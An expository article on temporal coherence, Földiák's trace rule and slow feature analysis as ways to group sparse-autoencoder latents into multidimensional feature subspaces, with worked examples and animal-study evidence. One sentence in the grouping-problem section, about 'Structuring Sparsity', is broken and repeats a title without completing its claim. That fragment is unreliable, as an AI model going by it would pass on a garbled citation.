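# Temporal coherence and slowness as criteria for grouping features into subspaces

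## Background: features, subspaces and the grouping problem

Temporal coherence is a family of criteria for unsupervised learning (learning without labels) that use the order in which data arrive. These criteria select or group the components of a signal by how they change from one moment to the next. One version selects outputs that change slowly. Another groups components that tend to be active during the same stretches of time, whatever their values. Researchers developed these ideas from about 1990, largely for vision. The light falling on a retina changes quickly while the object in view stays the same, so whatever changes slowly in the signal is a fair guess at what the object is.

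Temporal coherence and slowness can also be tried as grouping criteria in language models, a newer setting for them. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents some properties of its text with several numbers at once, but the standard tools for decomposing its activations return those numbers separately. Because text has an order, one could try to work out which numbers belong together from how they vary along the text.

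### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, while MLP layers work on each position separately.

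The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, would not change the model's behavior. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and researchers have to find meaningful directions from the data.

Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature, some property of the input, along a direction $W_i$, so that several features active at once with values $x_i$ add up to $\sum_i x_i W_i$. If the directions had to be orthogonal, a vector of $d$ dimensions could hold only $d$ features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored more than two, along non-orthogonal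 directions, when the features were mostly zero. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, since one active feature makes others look slightly active, but sparse features rarely coincide and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors.

How much of this happens in large models is less settled than it once seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as the learned dictionaries many researchers had used instead. But the residual stream, unlike MLP neurons, has no privileged basis, so a learned dictionary is still the natural starting point there.

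### Sparse autoencoders

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions out of many. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes a non-negative activation for each latent $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i ,$$

and a decoder adds up the corresponding unit vectors $d_i$:

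$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix and $b_d$, $b_e$ are biases. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours sparse codes. Bricken and colleagues had 512 neurons to explain and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Working out that many coefficients from so few numbers looks hopeless, and it would be if most of the coefficients were not zero. They worked on MLP activations, but the same equations apply to the residual stream.

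Two things about this loss matter for what follows. It gives each latent exactly one direction. And it treats the activation vectors as an unordered heap: shuffle all the tokens of the training set and the loss stays the same. (Some recent variants add a term that depends on the order.)

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features do not fit on one direction. The definition comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. For them a $d_f$-dimensional feature is a function $f$ that maps some subset of inputs to $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$, and the feature is active on that subset. Any two unrelated one-dimensional features would make a two-dimensional one if nothing more were required, so they add a test of reducibility. Rotate and shift the coordinates of $f$ and split them into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature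 is reducible if, for some choice of rotation and shift, the distribution over inputs where it is active meets either of these conditions:

- it is separable, meaning $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, so that the parts are independent;
- it is a mixture, $p(a,b)=w\,p(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,q(a,b)$ with $0<w<1$, where $\delta(b)$ fixes $b$ at zero and the two terms do not overlap.

The second condition is meant to catch features whose parts never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might be separable, while dog breeds, each with its own axis, would be a mixture. A feature is multidimensional in the strict sense if it is neither separable nor a mixture under any rotation and shift.

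Engels and colleagues' best-known example is the day of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found a plane of the activation space in which the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. Neither coordinate of the plane is a feature by itself. The first only partly identifies the day, and its value limits what the second can be, so the pair is not separable. Under a strict reading of the mixture condition, seven isolated points would not count as irreducible, because a line through any two of them holds two-sevenths of the data (if the days are equally common) and so counts as a lower-dimensional part. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. They also checked whether anything lies between the points, and found that in a late layer of Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day lies towards the day before and "very late" towards the day after.

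Finding the days arranged in a circle doesn't show that the model uses the circle. To test this, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 right and Llama 29. They then changed only the position on the circle, replacing the rest of the activation with its average over prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer with that of another prompt. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. So the plane seems to work as one unit in this task, at least for these models.

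They did not find many other examples this clear, and they could not tell whether their search was too weak or such features are rare.

### The grouping problem

An SAE cannot represent the weekday circle with one latent. It could code every day with the same few latents spanning the plane, but the penalty on total activation discourages this. For example, coding a point at distance $r$ from the centre, halfway between two orthogonal decoder directions, requires a total activation of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ with those two latents, but only $r$ with a single latent that points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that, for a feature spread evenly over a sphere, adding a direction inside the subspace can lower the penalised loss even when the dictionary already contains a basis for that subspace.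 Their proof covers only this type of penalty, not alternatives such as keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

If at most $k$ latents may be active for a feature of dimension $d_i>k$ and radius $t$, keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ everywhere requires at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d_i-k)/k}$ directions. For a circle and a single active latent, the number grows like $t/\varepsilon$. Simple trigonometry shows that keeping the error to at most 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 non-negative latents.

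In practice, SAEs can spread a feature over many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 latents of an SAE for Mistral 7B by their response to names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to the months' representation accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none represented features such as the weekdays or the years with a compact set of latents. Many partly redundant latents represented each feature, and each latent responded to a region of the feature's curve.

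The grouping problem is to determine which components share a subspace. A linear code, whether an SAE or an older method, returns the components $s_1,\dots,s_K$ individually, so they have to be grouped by some other means.

Engels and colleagues linked SAE latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity and took each connected cluster as a candidate group. This assumes that an SAE will tile a plane with many latents, so that neighbours point in similar directions. The method found the weekday circle, but it fails if the SAE uses a few orthogonal latents for the plane, because their cosine similarity is zero even though they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared cosine similarity with activity statistics on the top three latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Neither cosine similarity nor plain correlation of activation sizes sorted the nine latents into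 their three sets. Two other measures did: the probability that one latent is active given that another is active, and the couplings of an Ising model, which estimate how strongly two latents favour or exclude each other after accounting for the rest of the population. Nine latents is a small test, but cosine similarity's failure is what one would expect from the geometry.

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that grouping latents by activity has its own problem. Two latents may be active together because they code one feature, or because they code two separate features that tend to occur in the same text.

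One can also build the groups in beforehand. *Structuring Sparsity*, a 2026 paper *Structuring Sparsity* (2026)

The block-sparse featurizer divides the code into blocks of $b$ latents and applies sparsity to whole blocks. In the variant that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norm, so a whole colour circle can activate as one unit. However, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) starts from the observation that a group with room for a concept does not ensure that training gathers the concept there. None of these methods, whether they form groups before or after training, uses the order of the tokens.

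### Three statistics that are easy to confuse

Bringing in time means measuring how components at one step relate to components at another, and there is more than one way to do it. Let $s_k(t)$ be component $k$ at step $t$, and let $\tau$ be the lag, the number of steps between two measurements. Value persistence is the correlation of a component's signed value with its own later value:

$$V_k(\tau)=\mathrm{corr}\big(s_k(t),\,s_k(t+\tau)\big).$$

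The energy coherence of one component replaces the values by their squares, which removes the sign:

$$E_{kk}(\tau)=\mathrm{corr}\big(s_k(t)^2,\,s_k(t+\tau)^2\big).$$

Energy coherence between two components compares the square of one with the later square of another:

$$E_{jk}(\tau)=\mathrm{corr}\big(s_j(t)^2,\,s_k(t+\tau)^2\big),\qquad j\neq k.$$

In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen used quantities closely related to both energy measures. For single components, they maximised the sum over $k$ of the average of $g(s_k(t))\,g(s_k(t-\Delta t))$, where $g$ is an even, convex function such as the square. For pairs, they fitted a matrix $M$ that predicts the absolute values of all components from those one step earlier, and treated a large entry $M(i,j)$ as a sign that components $i$ and $j$ belong near each other.

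Value persistence and energy coherence are easily confused because they often rise together. For a Gaussian signal, energy coherence is the square of value persistence, so a persistence of 0.9 gives an energy coherence of 0.81. But a signal can have high energy coherence without any value persistence, for example when its sign flips at random from step to step while its amplitude stays large or small for long stretches.

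Only $E_{jk}$ concerns a pair of components, so only it bears directly on grouping. At lag zero, it doesn't depend on time order and measures co-activation, much like the statistics computed on shuffled tokens. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, 2014) describes this correlation of energies as the main dependency left in natural images after independent component analysis, which looks for components that are as independent as possible. Any case for temporal grouping must therefore depend on what $E_{jk}$ adds at lags above zero.

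### The two-plane test signal

A small synthetic signal makes the differences concrete. It has four components in two planes:

$$s_1=g_A\cos\varphi_A,\quad s_2=g_A\sin\varphi_A,\quad s_3=g_B\cos\varphi_B,\quad s_4=g_B\sin\varphi_B.$$

Each gate, $g_A$ or $g_B$, equals 1 (open) on 10% of steps and 0 (closed) otherwise, with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. A two-state Markov chain has these properties if an open gate stays open with probability 0.91 and a closed gate opens with probability 0.01. Open stretches then last about 11 steps on average, and closed stretches last 100. Each phase, $\varphi_A$ or $\varphi_B$, is drawn independently at every step from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. The gates and phases are mutually independent.

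The right grouping is {1,2}, {3,4}. While gate A is open, the first two components trace a circle evenly. No rotation or shift makes that circle separable or a mixture, so they belong together. The two pairs are independent of each other, so a group of all four would be reducible.

Value persistence gives no help in finding this. Every component has mean zero, and for the first one

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1(t)s_1(t+1)]=\mathbb{E}[g_A(t)g_A(t+1)]\;\mathbb{E}[\cos\varphi_A(t)]\;\mathbb{E}[\cos\varphi_A(t+1)]=0.091\times 0\times 0=0 .$$

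The first factor contains the gate's persistence, but the phase cancels it. The same calculation applies to the other three components and to every lag above zero. It also applies to products of two different components, so no fixed weighted sum of the four has any value persistence either.

Ordinary correlation within a step also fails to distinguish the correct grouping {1,2}, {3,4} from {1,3}, {2,4}. Each component has variance $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$, and every pair is uncorrelated because $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$ averages to zero, so the covariance matrix is 0.05 times the identity under either grouping. But the squares of the components in the correct plane sum to the gate at every step, $s_1^2+s_2^2=g_A$, so that plane's energy has the gate's autocorrelation of 0.9.

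## Trace learning: joining patterns that follow one another

In the two-plane signal, components that belong together are active at the same moments, but in other signals they may never be. When a bar drifts across the visual field, a detector for its first position stops responding just as a detector for the next position starts. Their activity at any single moment doesn't show that the two detectors are related, but they repeatedly respond one after the other.

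The visual system deals with this early, in the primary visual cortex (V1). Simple cells there respond to a bar of one orientation at one place, while complex cells prefer one orientation but respond to it anywhere within a small region. Földiák (1991), in *Learning invariance from transformation sequences*, proposed a rule by which a complex cell could learn this tolerance to position from exposure to moving patterns alone.

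### The rule in three steps

In ordinary Hebbian learning, a connection grows when its input and the receiving unit are active together. Földiák replaced the unit's present activity with a decaying average of its recent activity, called the trace. Let $x_j$ be the inputs, $w_j$ the weights and $y=\sum_j w_jx_j$ the unit's response (real models add a nonlinearity). Rolls and Milward (2000), in *A Model of Invariant Object Recognition in the Visual System*, give a version that they describe as equivalent to Földiák's, and to a still earlier rule of Sutton and Barto:

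$$\bar y(t)=(1-\eta)\,y(t)+\eta\,\bar y(t-1),\qquad \Delta w_j=\alpha\,\bar y(t)\,x_j(t).$$

Here $\eta$ sets how much of the old trace is kept at each step, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After every update, the model rescales the weight vector to a fixed length. Adding a multiple of the input and then rescaling turns the weight vector towards the current input, and a larger trace turns it further.

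Suppose a unit has three inputs, each of which equals 1 when the bar is at its position and 0 otherwise. At first the unit responds only to position 1, so its weights are (1, 0, 0). Let the bar move from left to right, with $\eta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. These values are far too high for real use, but they make the changes visible.

| Step | Bar at position | Response $y$ | Trace $\bar y$ | Weights after the step |
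|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | (0.992, 0.124, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.125 | (0.990, 0.124, 0.062) |

At the second step the unit doesn't respond, but it still learns because half of the trace from the first step remains. From then on it responds weakly to a bar at position 2. If the same sweep comes again after the trace fades, the last two weights rise to 0.24 and 0.13.

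The end point is easy to work out for sweeps that go equally often in both directions, with a small learning rate. Averaged over the two directions, a sweep changes the weights by $\alpha M w$, where

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.125&0.0625\\0.125&0.5&0.125\\0.0625&0.125&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeating this and rescaling the weights brings them to the leading eigenvector of $M$, about (0.54, 0.64, 0.54). The unit then responds almost equally at all three positions. Without the trace ($\eta=0$), $M$ is the identity matrix and the weights stay at (1, 0, 0).

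Földiák's own network learned invariance to shifts in retinal position from sequences of shifting patterns. Its inputs came from a bank of simulated simple cells, and its output units came to behave like complex cells (Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan, 2024, *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*). The output units competed, and only the winner was active. Some competition of this kind is essential. Rescaling stops the weights from shrinking or exploding, but a unit could still collapse to a constant, useless output by learning to respond to everything, and all the units could still learn the same thing.

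### VisNet

In *Learning invariant responses to the natural transformations of objects*, Wallis, Rolls and Földiák (1993) put the rule into a four-layer network, later named VisNet. Each layer had 32 × 32 cells, and each cell received 50 connections, mostly from a small patch of the layer below, so cells in higher layers could draw on more of the image. Cells inhibited their neighbours, rather than competing for a single winner as in Földiák's network. The value of $\eta$ was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

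They trained the networks by sweeping three shapes made of edges, such as a T, across the input 1,000 times in random order. They then measured how much each cell's response varied with the shape and how much with the shape's position, and ranked the cells by the ratio of the first to the second. Networks trained with the trace had cells with much higher ratios than networks trained without it or left untrained, so the converging connections could not produce these ratios alone. Three shapes make a very easy test, though, and Rolls and Milward note that the early work on VisNet used at most seven stimuli in training.

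The trace could also join the last view of one object to the first view of the next. Wallis and colleagues argued that such links do not build up, because no particular object consistently follows another. Rolls and Milward compared networks that reset the trace between stimuli with networks that did not, and found that good performance did not require the reset. This depends on the objects appearing in a fairly random order. If one object nearly always followed another, the rule could not distinguish them from two views of the same object.

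Rolls and Milward also found that VisNet worked better when the trace contained only activity from earlier presentations, so that the update used $\bar y(t-1)$ instead of $\bar y(t)$. In the three-position example, this removes the part of the update that strengthens whatever input already drives the unit, and leaves only the part that links positions.

Isolated shapes on an empty background are also much easier to learn from than real scenes. Masquelier, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Learning complex cell invariance from natural videos*, say that very few earlier algorithms could learn from cluttered natural sequences. Their variant strengthens connections only between the most active cells. When they trained it on natural videos, its complex units learned to pool simple units with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions.

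### What the rule groups

Trace learning groups the inputs that one unit pools, but whether that group is a subspace depends on how the unit combines them. A unit that computes $\sum_j w_jx_j$ from signed components measures the signal along a single direction, however many inputs it has. A unit that sums squared components with equal weights computes the energy in a subspace, which stays the same when the signal rotates within that subspace. Masquelier and colleagues' complex units instead approximate the maximum of their inputs. In one plane of the two-plane signal, with its gate open, the sum of squares is always 1, but the larger of $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$ varies between 0.71 and 1 as the phase changes.

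The same signal shows how much depends on the squaring. If the four raw components are the inputs, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w]=\alpha(1-\eta)\sum_{k\ge 0}\eta^k\,\mathbb{E}[y(t-k)\,s(t)].$$

Every term with $k>0$ is zero because the components' values do not persist over time. The remaining term is proportional to $w$, so rescaling cancels it. The trace therefore has no effect on average, so the unit does not learn which components belong together.

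With the squares as inputs, the rule does group components by plane. Suppose a unit responds only to $s_1^2$. With $\eta=0.5$, its weight on $s_2^2$ at first grows 6.7 times as fast as its weight on $s_3^2$. Without a trace, the ratio is already 5, because components in the same plane are active at the same steps. Most of the grouping here therefore comes from ordinary co-activation, and the trace only sharpens it. A single unit would eventually weight all four squares equally, because even independent gates are sometimes open together, so units must compete to keep the planes separate.

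The trace is most useful when the inputs never coincide, as with the moving bar, but this makes it a problematic way to find multidimensional features. If each position of the bar has its own axis and only one is active at a time, the positions form a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, like the dog breeds. They would count as separate features, but the trace rule would still join them. That is the right result for a complex cell, which should treat different positions as equivalent, but the wrong one if the aim is to find subspaces that do not split into exclusive parts.

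### Do brains learn from succession?

If the brain learns to group images because they follow one another, then repeatedly showing it one object followed by a different one should teach it to treat the two as the same. *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (Li and DiCarlo, 2008) tested this in monkeys, with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area where neurons prefer some objects to others and keep that preference when the object moves.

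*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) describes an experiment in which a macaque looked at a blank screen, an object appeared above or below its centre of gaze, and the animal moved its eyes to look at it. For one of the two positions, the experimenters consistently swapped the object for another during the eye movement. They made no swap at the other position, which served as a control. At the swapped position, the monkey therefore repeatedly saw one object at the edge of its view and, a moment later, a different one at the centre.

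Neurons that had preferred the first object to the second lost some of that preference at the swapped position, and some reversed it. According to Matteucci and colleagues, the change built up over a few hours of exposure and did not depend on the size or timing of rewards. The control position matters because general fatigue or familiarity would have affected both positions.

Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, connected such changes to behaviour. They simulated a population of these neurons with a rule that makes responses to consecutive images more similar. A simple readout of the population accounted for how human subjects' accuracy changed after they saw the same kind of altered sequences.

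Swapping objects in an adult animal shows that succession can change a representation, but not that a representation needs succession to develop. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020) tested whether it does in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*. They raised one group of young rats on natural movies throughout the critical period, when the visual cortex is most plastic, and another on the same movies with the frames in scrambled order. Both groups saw the same images, but only the first saw them change continuously.

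The rats shown scrambled movies had far fewer complex cells in V1, and those cells signalled orientation less reliably across positions. Their simple cells developed normally and were just as sharply tuned to orientation. So continuity seems to matter for tolerance but not for selectivity. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* (2009) had predicted the result for simple cells. Shuffling the video frames damaged parts of the model's representation, but units resembling simple cells still emerged.

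*Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity* (2019) reports a negative result from a swap experiment on V1 in adult rats. The rats repeatedly saw a striped pattern whose orientation and stripe spacing changed at the same moment. The trace hypothesis predicts weaker orientation selectivity at the swapped spacing, but the experimenters found no change. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that V1 becomes rigid after the critical period while higher areas stay plastic. This is plausible, since the rearing study found its effect in the same area at an earlier age, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

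Even the positive results support learning from temporal contiguity in general, not Földiák's equation in particular. The 2023 plasticity model, which combines a Hebbian term with a predictive one, reproduces both the swapped-object result and the effect of scrambled rearing.

### Could similarity do the same work?

Successive views of an object are usually similar as well as close in time. Stringer and colleagues argued in *Learning invariant object recognition in the visual system with continuous transformations* (2006) that this similarity can itself produce invariance. Their alternative to trace learning, continuous transformation learning, maps similar input patterns to the same unit and needs no memory of past activity.

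For example, suppose a wider bar covers positions 1 and 2, then moves to cover 2 and 3. A unit with weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) responds to the second pattern because both patterns include position 2. Plain Hebbian learning then strengthens the weight of every active input, including position 3. With $\alpha=0.5$, one step changes the weights to about (0.53, 0.80, 0.27). The third weight grows without using a trace, and the next overlapping pattern can add another position in the same way.

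This is a serious objection because anything that moves smoothly provides both cues. A trace rule that works on natural video may therefore succeed partly because of overlap. To separate the two cues, an experiment has to remove one and keep the other.

The swap across an eye movement separates closeness in time from similarity fairly well. Two different objects in different places overlap little, and the change is abrupt, yet the neurons still learned the false association. Matteucci and colleagues report a similar result in people, who came to confuse two objects after experimenters swapped them during eye movements. Similarity alone also does not easily explain the results with scrambled movies. Those movies still contained all the similar frames, so a rule that ignored order should have found them. However, scrambling also removed the similarity between one frame and the next, so the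 rat study does not rule out a mechanism that needs both similarity and closeness in time.

Other experiments suggest that similarity between successive views does help. In some studies with rotating faces, people learned to link two different faces only if one changed smoothly into the other. Studies with other objects, however, found learning even when the views came in random order. Newly hatched chicks formed more invariant representations when they grew up with smoothly rotating objects than with objects that jumped between views, and faster rotation led to less invariance. Matteucci and colleagues think that temporal continuity is essential and that spatial continuity makes learning easier, but they acknowledge that not everyone agrees.

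## Slow feature analysis: finding the slowest functions of a signal

Földiák's trace rule specifies how a unit's weights change at each step, but not what quantity the trained unit ends up optimising. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, instead first defined a good output as one that varies as slowly as possible, then solved directly for the functions that produce it. Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis*, derived a version of slow feature analysis (SFA) that learns one step at a time. Its updates to the incoming weights are similar to Földiák's, though not identical.

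### The objective

Let $x(t)$ be the input, a vector that changes over time. SFA looks for functions $g_1,g_2,\dots$ within some chosen class, such that the outputs $y_j(t)=g_j(x(t))$ change as little as possible from one step to the next. With $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the average over time, it minimises

$$\Delta(y_j)=\big\langle\big(y_j(t+1)-y_j(t)\big)^2\big\rangle$$

subject to

$$\langle y_j\rangle=0,\qquad \langle y_j^2\rangle=1,\qquad \langle y_i\,y_j\rangle=0\ \text{ for } i<j .$$

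Without constraints, the best output is a constant, which has $\Delta=0$ but is useless. This is the simplest form of collapse. Shrinking any output by a factor of ten would also cut its $\Delta$ by a factor of a hundred without changing its shape. Fixing the variance at 1 prevents both. The zero-mean constraint is needed because a constant output of 1 also has a mean square of 1 and would otherwise pass. The third constraint, decorrelation, prevents the second output from being a copy of the first. It also orders the outputs, so that the first is the slowest in the class, the second is the slowest that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

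For an output with zero mean and unit variance, expanding the square gives an identity that Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, also use:

$$\Delta(y)=2-2\,\langle y(t+1)\,y(t)\rangle .$$

So slowness depends only on the output's value persistence at lag one, and $\Delta$ decreases as that persistence increases. A signal whose successive values are uncorrelated has $\Delta=2$, and one with an autocorrelation of 0.9 has $\Delta=2(1-0.9)=0.2$.

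Each $g_j$ must also compute its output from the current input alone. If it could average over past inputs, it could make any signal slow by smoothing it. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a web page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, describes such smoothing as an easy but useless way to get a slow output. Because the functions have to work instantaneously, their output can be slow only if the input already contains something slow, however well hidden.

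### The algorithm

Searching over all possible functions is hard, so Wiskott and Sejnowski's method searches only over weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, which reduces the problem to linear algebra. The list usually contains every component of the input signal and every product of two components, including squares, for a total of $d+d(d+1)/2$ functions when the signal has $d$ components.

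The Bochum page gives a simple example of why products help. A point moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. Both coordinates of the point change quickly, and no weighted sum of the two isolates the drift. But if the parabola is $x_2=x_1^2+c(t)$, then the drift $c(t)$ equals $x_2-x_1^2$, which is a weighted sum of functions on the list.

The steps are these:

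1. Expand the input into the list of functions and subtract the mean of each, which gives a vector $z(t)$.
2. Whiten $z$, that is, transform it linearly so that it has variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions. Any set of perpendicular unit vectors then gives outputs that satisfy all three constraints.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the step-to-step differences of the whitened signal, and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the signal changes least, and each eigenvalue is the $\Delta$ of its output.

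One can also do the last two steps at once. For an output $y=w^\top z$, let $A=\langle\dot z\dot z^\top\rangle$, with $\dot z(t)=z(t+1)-z(t)$, and let $B=\langle zz^\top\rangle$. The mean squared change relative to the variance is then

$$\frac{w^\top A\,w}{w^\top B\,w},$$

and the weight vectors that minimise it solve the generalised eigenproblem

$$A\,w=\lambda\,B\,w,\qquad \Delta(y)=\lambda .$$

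*Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018) describes the two routes as equivalent. With either one, the method finds the best solution in its class directly and cannot get stuck in a local minimum, which is an advantage over trace learning.

Whitening also means that the size of a signal doesn't matter to SFA. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance, can miss a slow signal that is small. Owens, Fulcher and Tamaki (2026) chose SFA for this reason in *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process*, where they wanted to recover a hidden parameter that slowly changes a system's behaviour. They computed 24 statistics of each measured variable in successive time windows and applied SFA to the results. Several of the statistics are correlated by construction, and PCA tends to pick up this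 shared variance whether or not it is related to the parameter. Their method did better than four others on a range of simulated chaotic systems, and in sleep recordings its slowest output closely tracked the depth of sleep.

### The two-plane signal

For the four components of the two-plane test signal, the quadratic list has 14 functions: the four components, their four squares and the six products of different components. The values of $\Delta$ below come from the signal's definition, with each function normalized to zero mean and unit variance.

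| Function | Autocorrelation at lag one | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| $s_1s_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $s_1^2$ | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| $s_1^2+s_3^2$ (wrong pair) | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| $s_1^2+s_2^2$ (right pair) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The single square has mean 0.05, and the mean of its square is $0.1\times\tfrac38=0.0375$, so its variance is $0.0375-0.0025=0.035$. Its covariance with its own next value is $0.091\times\tfrac14-0.0025=0.02025$. The ratio of this covariance to the variance is 0.58.

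To see why the right partner helps so much, split the square into two parts:

$$s_1^2=\tfrac12\,g_A+\tfrac12\,g_A\cos 2\varphi_A,\qquad s_2^2=\tfrac12\,g_A-\tfrac12\,g_A\cos 2\varphi_A .$$

The first part follows the gate and is slow. The second depends on the phase, so it is uncorrelated from one time step to the next. Adding $s_2^2$ cancels the phase part exactly. Adding $s_3^2$ can't cancel it, because $s_3$ has its own gate and phase, so that sum is no slower than a single square.

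Solving the full eigenproblem gives two eigenvalues of 0.2 and twelve of 2. The two slow directions span the weighted sums of the two planes' energies. The other twelve directions have no persistence. Slowness therefore pools the right components here, even though no component is slow on its own.

SFA can do this only because the gates open and close. If gate A were always open, $s_1^2+s_2^2$ would always equal 1. It would be perfectly slow but have no variance, so the unit-variance constraint would rule it out and SFA could not detect the plane. Such a constant combination can also cause numerical problems, because whitening divides by the variance in each direction. *On the numeric stability of the SFA implementation sfa-tk* (2009) addresses the instability that arises when the expanded signal has directions without variance.

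### Equally slow functions mix freely

The double eigenvalue of 0.2 is a problem. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two gates, each scaled to zero mean and unit variance. For any angle $\theta$, the output

$$y=a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$$

has unit variance and an autocorrelation of $0.9(\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=0.9$, so its $\Delta$ is 0.2 as well. At $\theta=0$ it is the energy of plane A. At 45 degrees it is the sum of all four squares, which would suggest one four-dimensional group instead of two planes. The objective has no preference between these. On a finite sample, the mixture that comes out depends on accidents of the data.

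Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a theoretical follow-up to the original article, proved in general that if several outputs have the same $\Delta$, any rotation among them gives an equally good solution. Outputs with different values of $\Delta$ don't have this freedom. If gate B had an autocorrelation of 0.8 instead of 0.9, its energy would have $\Delta=0.4$, and SFA would return the two planes' energies one after the other. But nothing guarantees that two unrelated features will persist for clearly different lengths of time, and when the difference is small, sampling noise can exceed it.

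The planes are not lost in the mixture, however. Every slow output of the test signal has the form

$$w_A(s_1^2+s_2^2)+w_B(s_3^2+s_4^2)$$

plus a constant, so the weights on the four squares come in equal pairs, and unless $w_A=w_B$ one can read the grouping off them. The same works if the components arrive scrambled by a rotation. Berkes and Wiskott rewrite any quadratic function as a weighted sum of squared filters (plus a linear part), using the eigenvectors of its matrix of coefficients. Where several filters have the same weight, the individual filters are arbitrary and only the subspace that they span is fixed. A multidimensional feature is just such a subspace. But looking for equal weights is a second criterion on top of slowness, and with estimated weights and dozens of equally slow features it would be much harder to apply than in this example.

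Richer function classes can also produce outputs that correspond to no plane. Sprekeler and Wiskott (2008), in *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis*, showed that when the function class has no limits and the input comes from statistically independent sources, the solutions are products of functions of the single sources. The $\Delta$ of a product is the sum of the $\Delta$s of its factors. In the test signal, the product $ab$ has an autocorrelation of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and so $\Delta=0.38$ (the sum rule gives 0.4 because it is for continuous time). Quadratic functions can't form this product, but polynomials of degree four can. It would then appear as the third output, ahead of the energy of any third plane whose gate had an autocorrelation of 0.8.

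### Free responses: when the input stops mattering

A richer class carries a more basic danger. Wiskott asked what the best possible outputs would be if the input imposed no restriction at all, so that the output could take any value at any time. He called these the optimal free responses. For a recording that starts at $t_A$ and lasts for a time $D$, they are

$$y_j(t)=\sqrt2\,\cos\!\Big(j\pi\,\frac{t-t_A}{D}\Big),\qquad j=1,2,\dots$$

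The first output is half a cosine wave stretched over the whole recording, the second is a full wave, and so on. They depend only on how much time has passed, so a different recording of the same length gives the same outputs.

SFA can reach these solutions whenever the function class is flexible enough to assign an arbitrary value to every time step. With $T$ distinct inputs, about $T$ independent functions are enough. SFA minimizes $\Delta$, so it favors these solutions. Over 1,000 steps, the first free response has a $\Delta$ of about $(\pi/1000)^2$, or 0.00001, which is some 20,000 times lower than that of the gates in the test signal. A very low $\Delta$ on the training data can therefore be a sign of overfitting.

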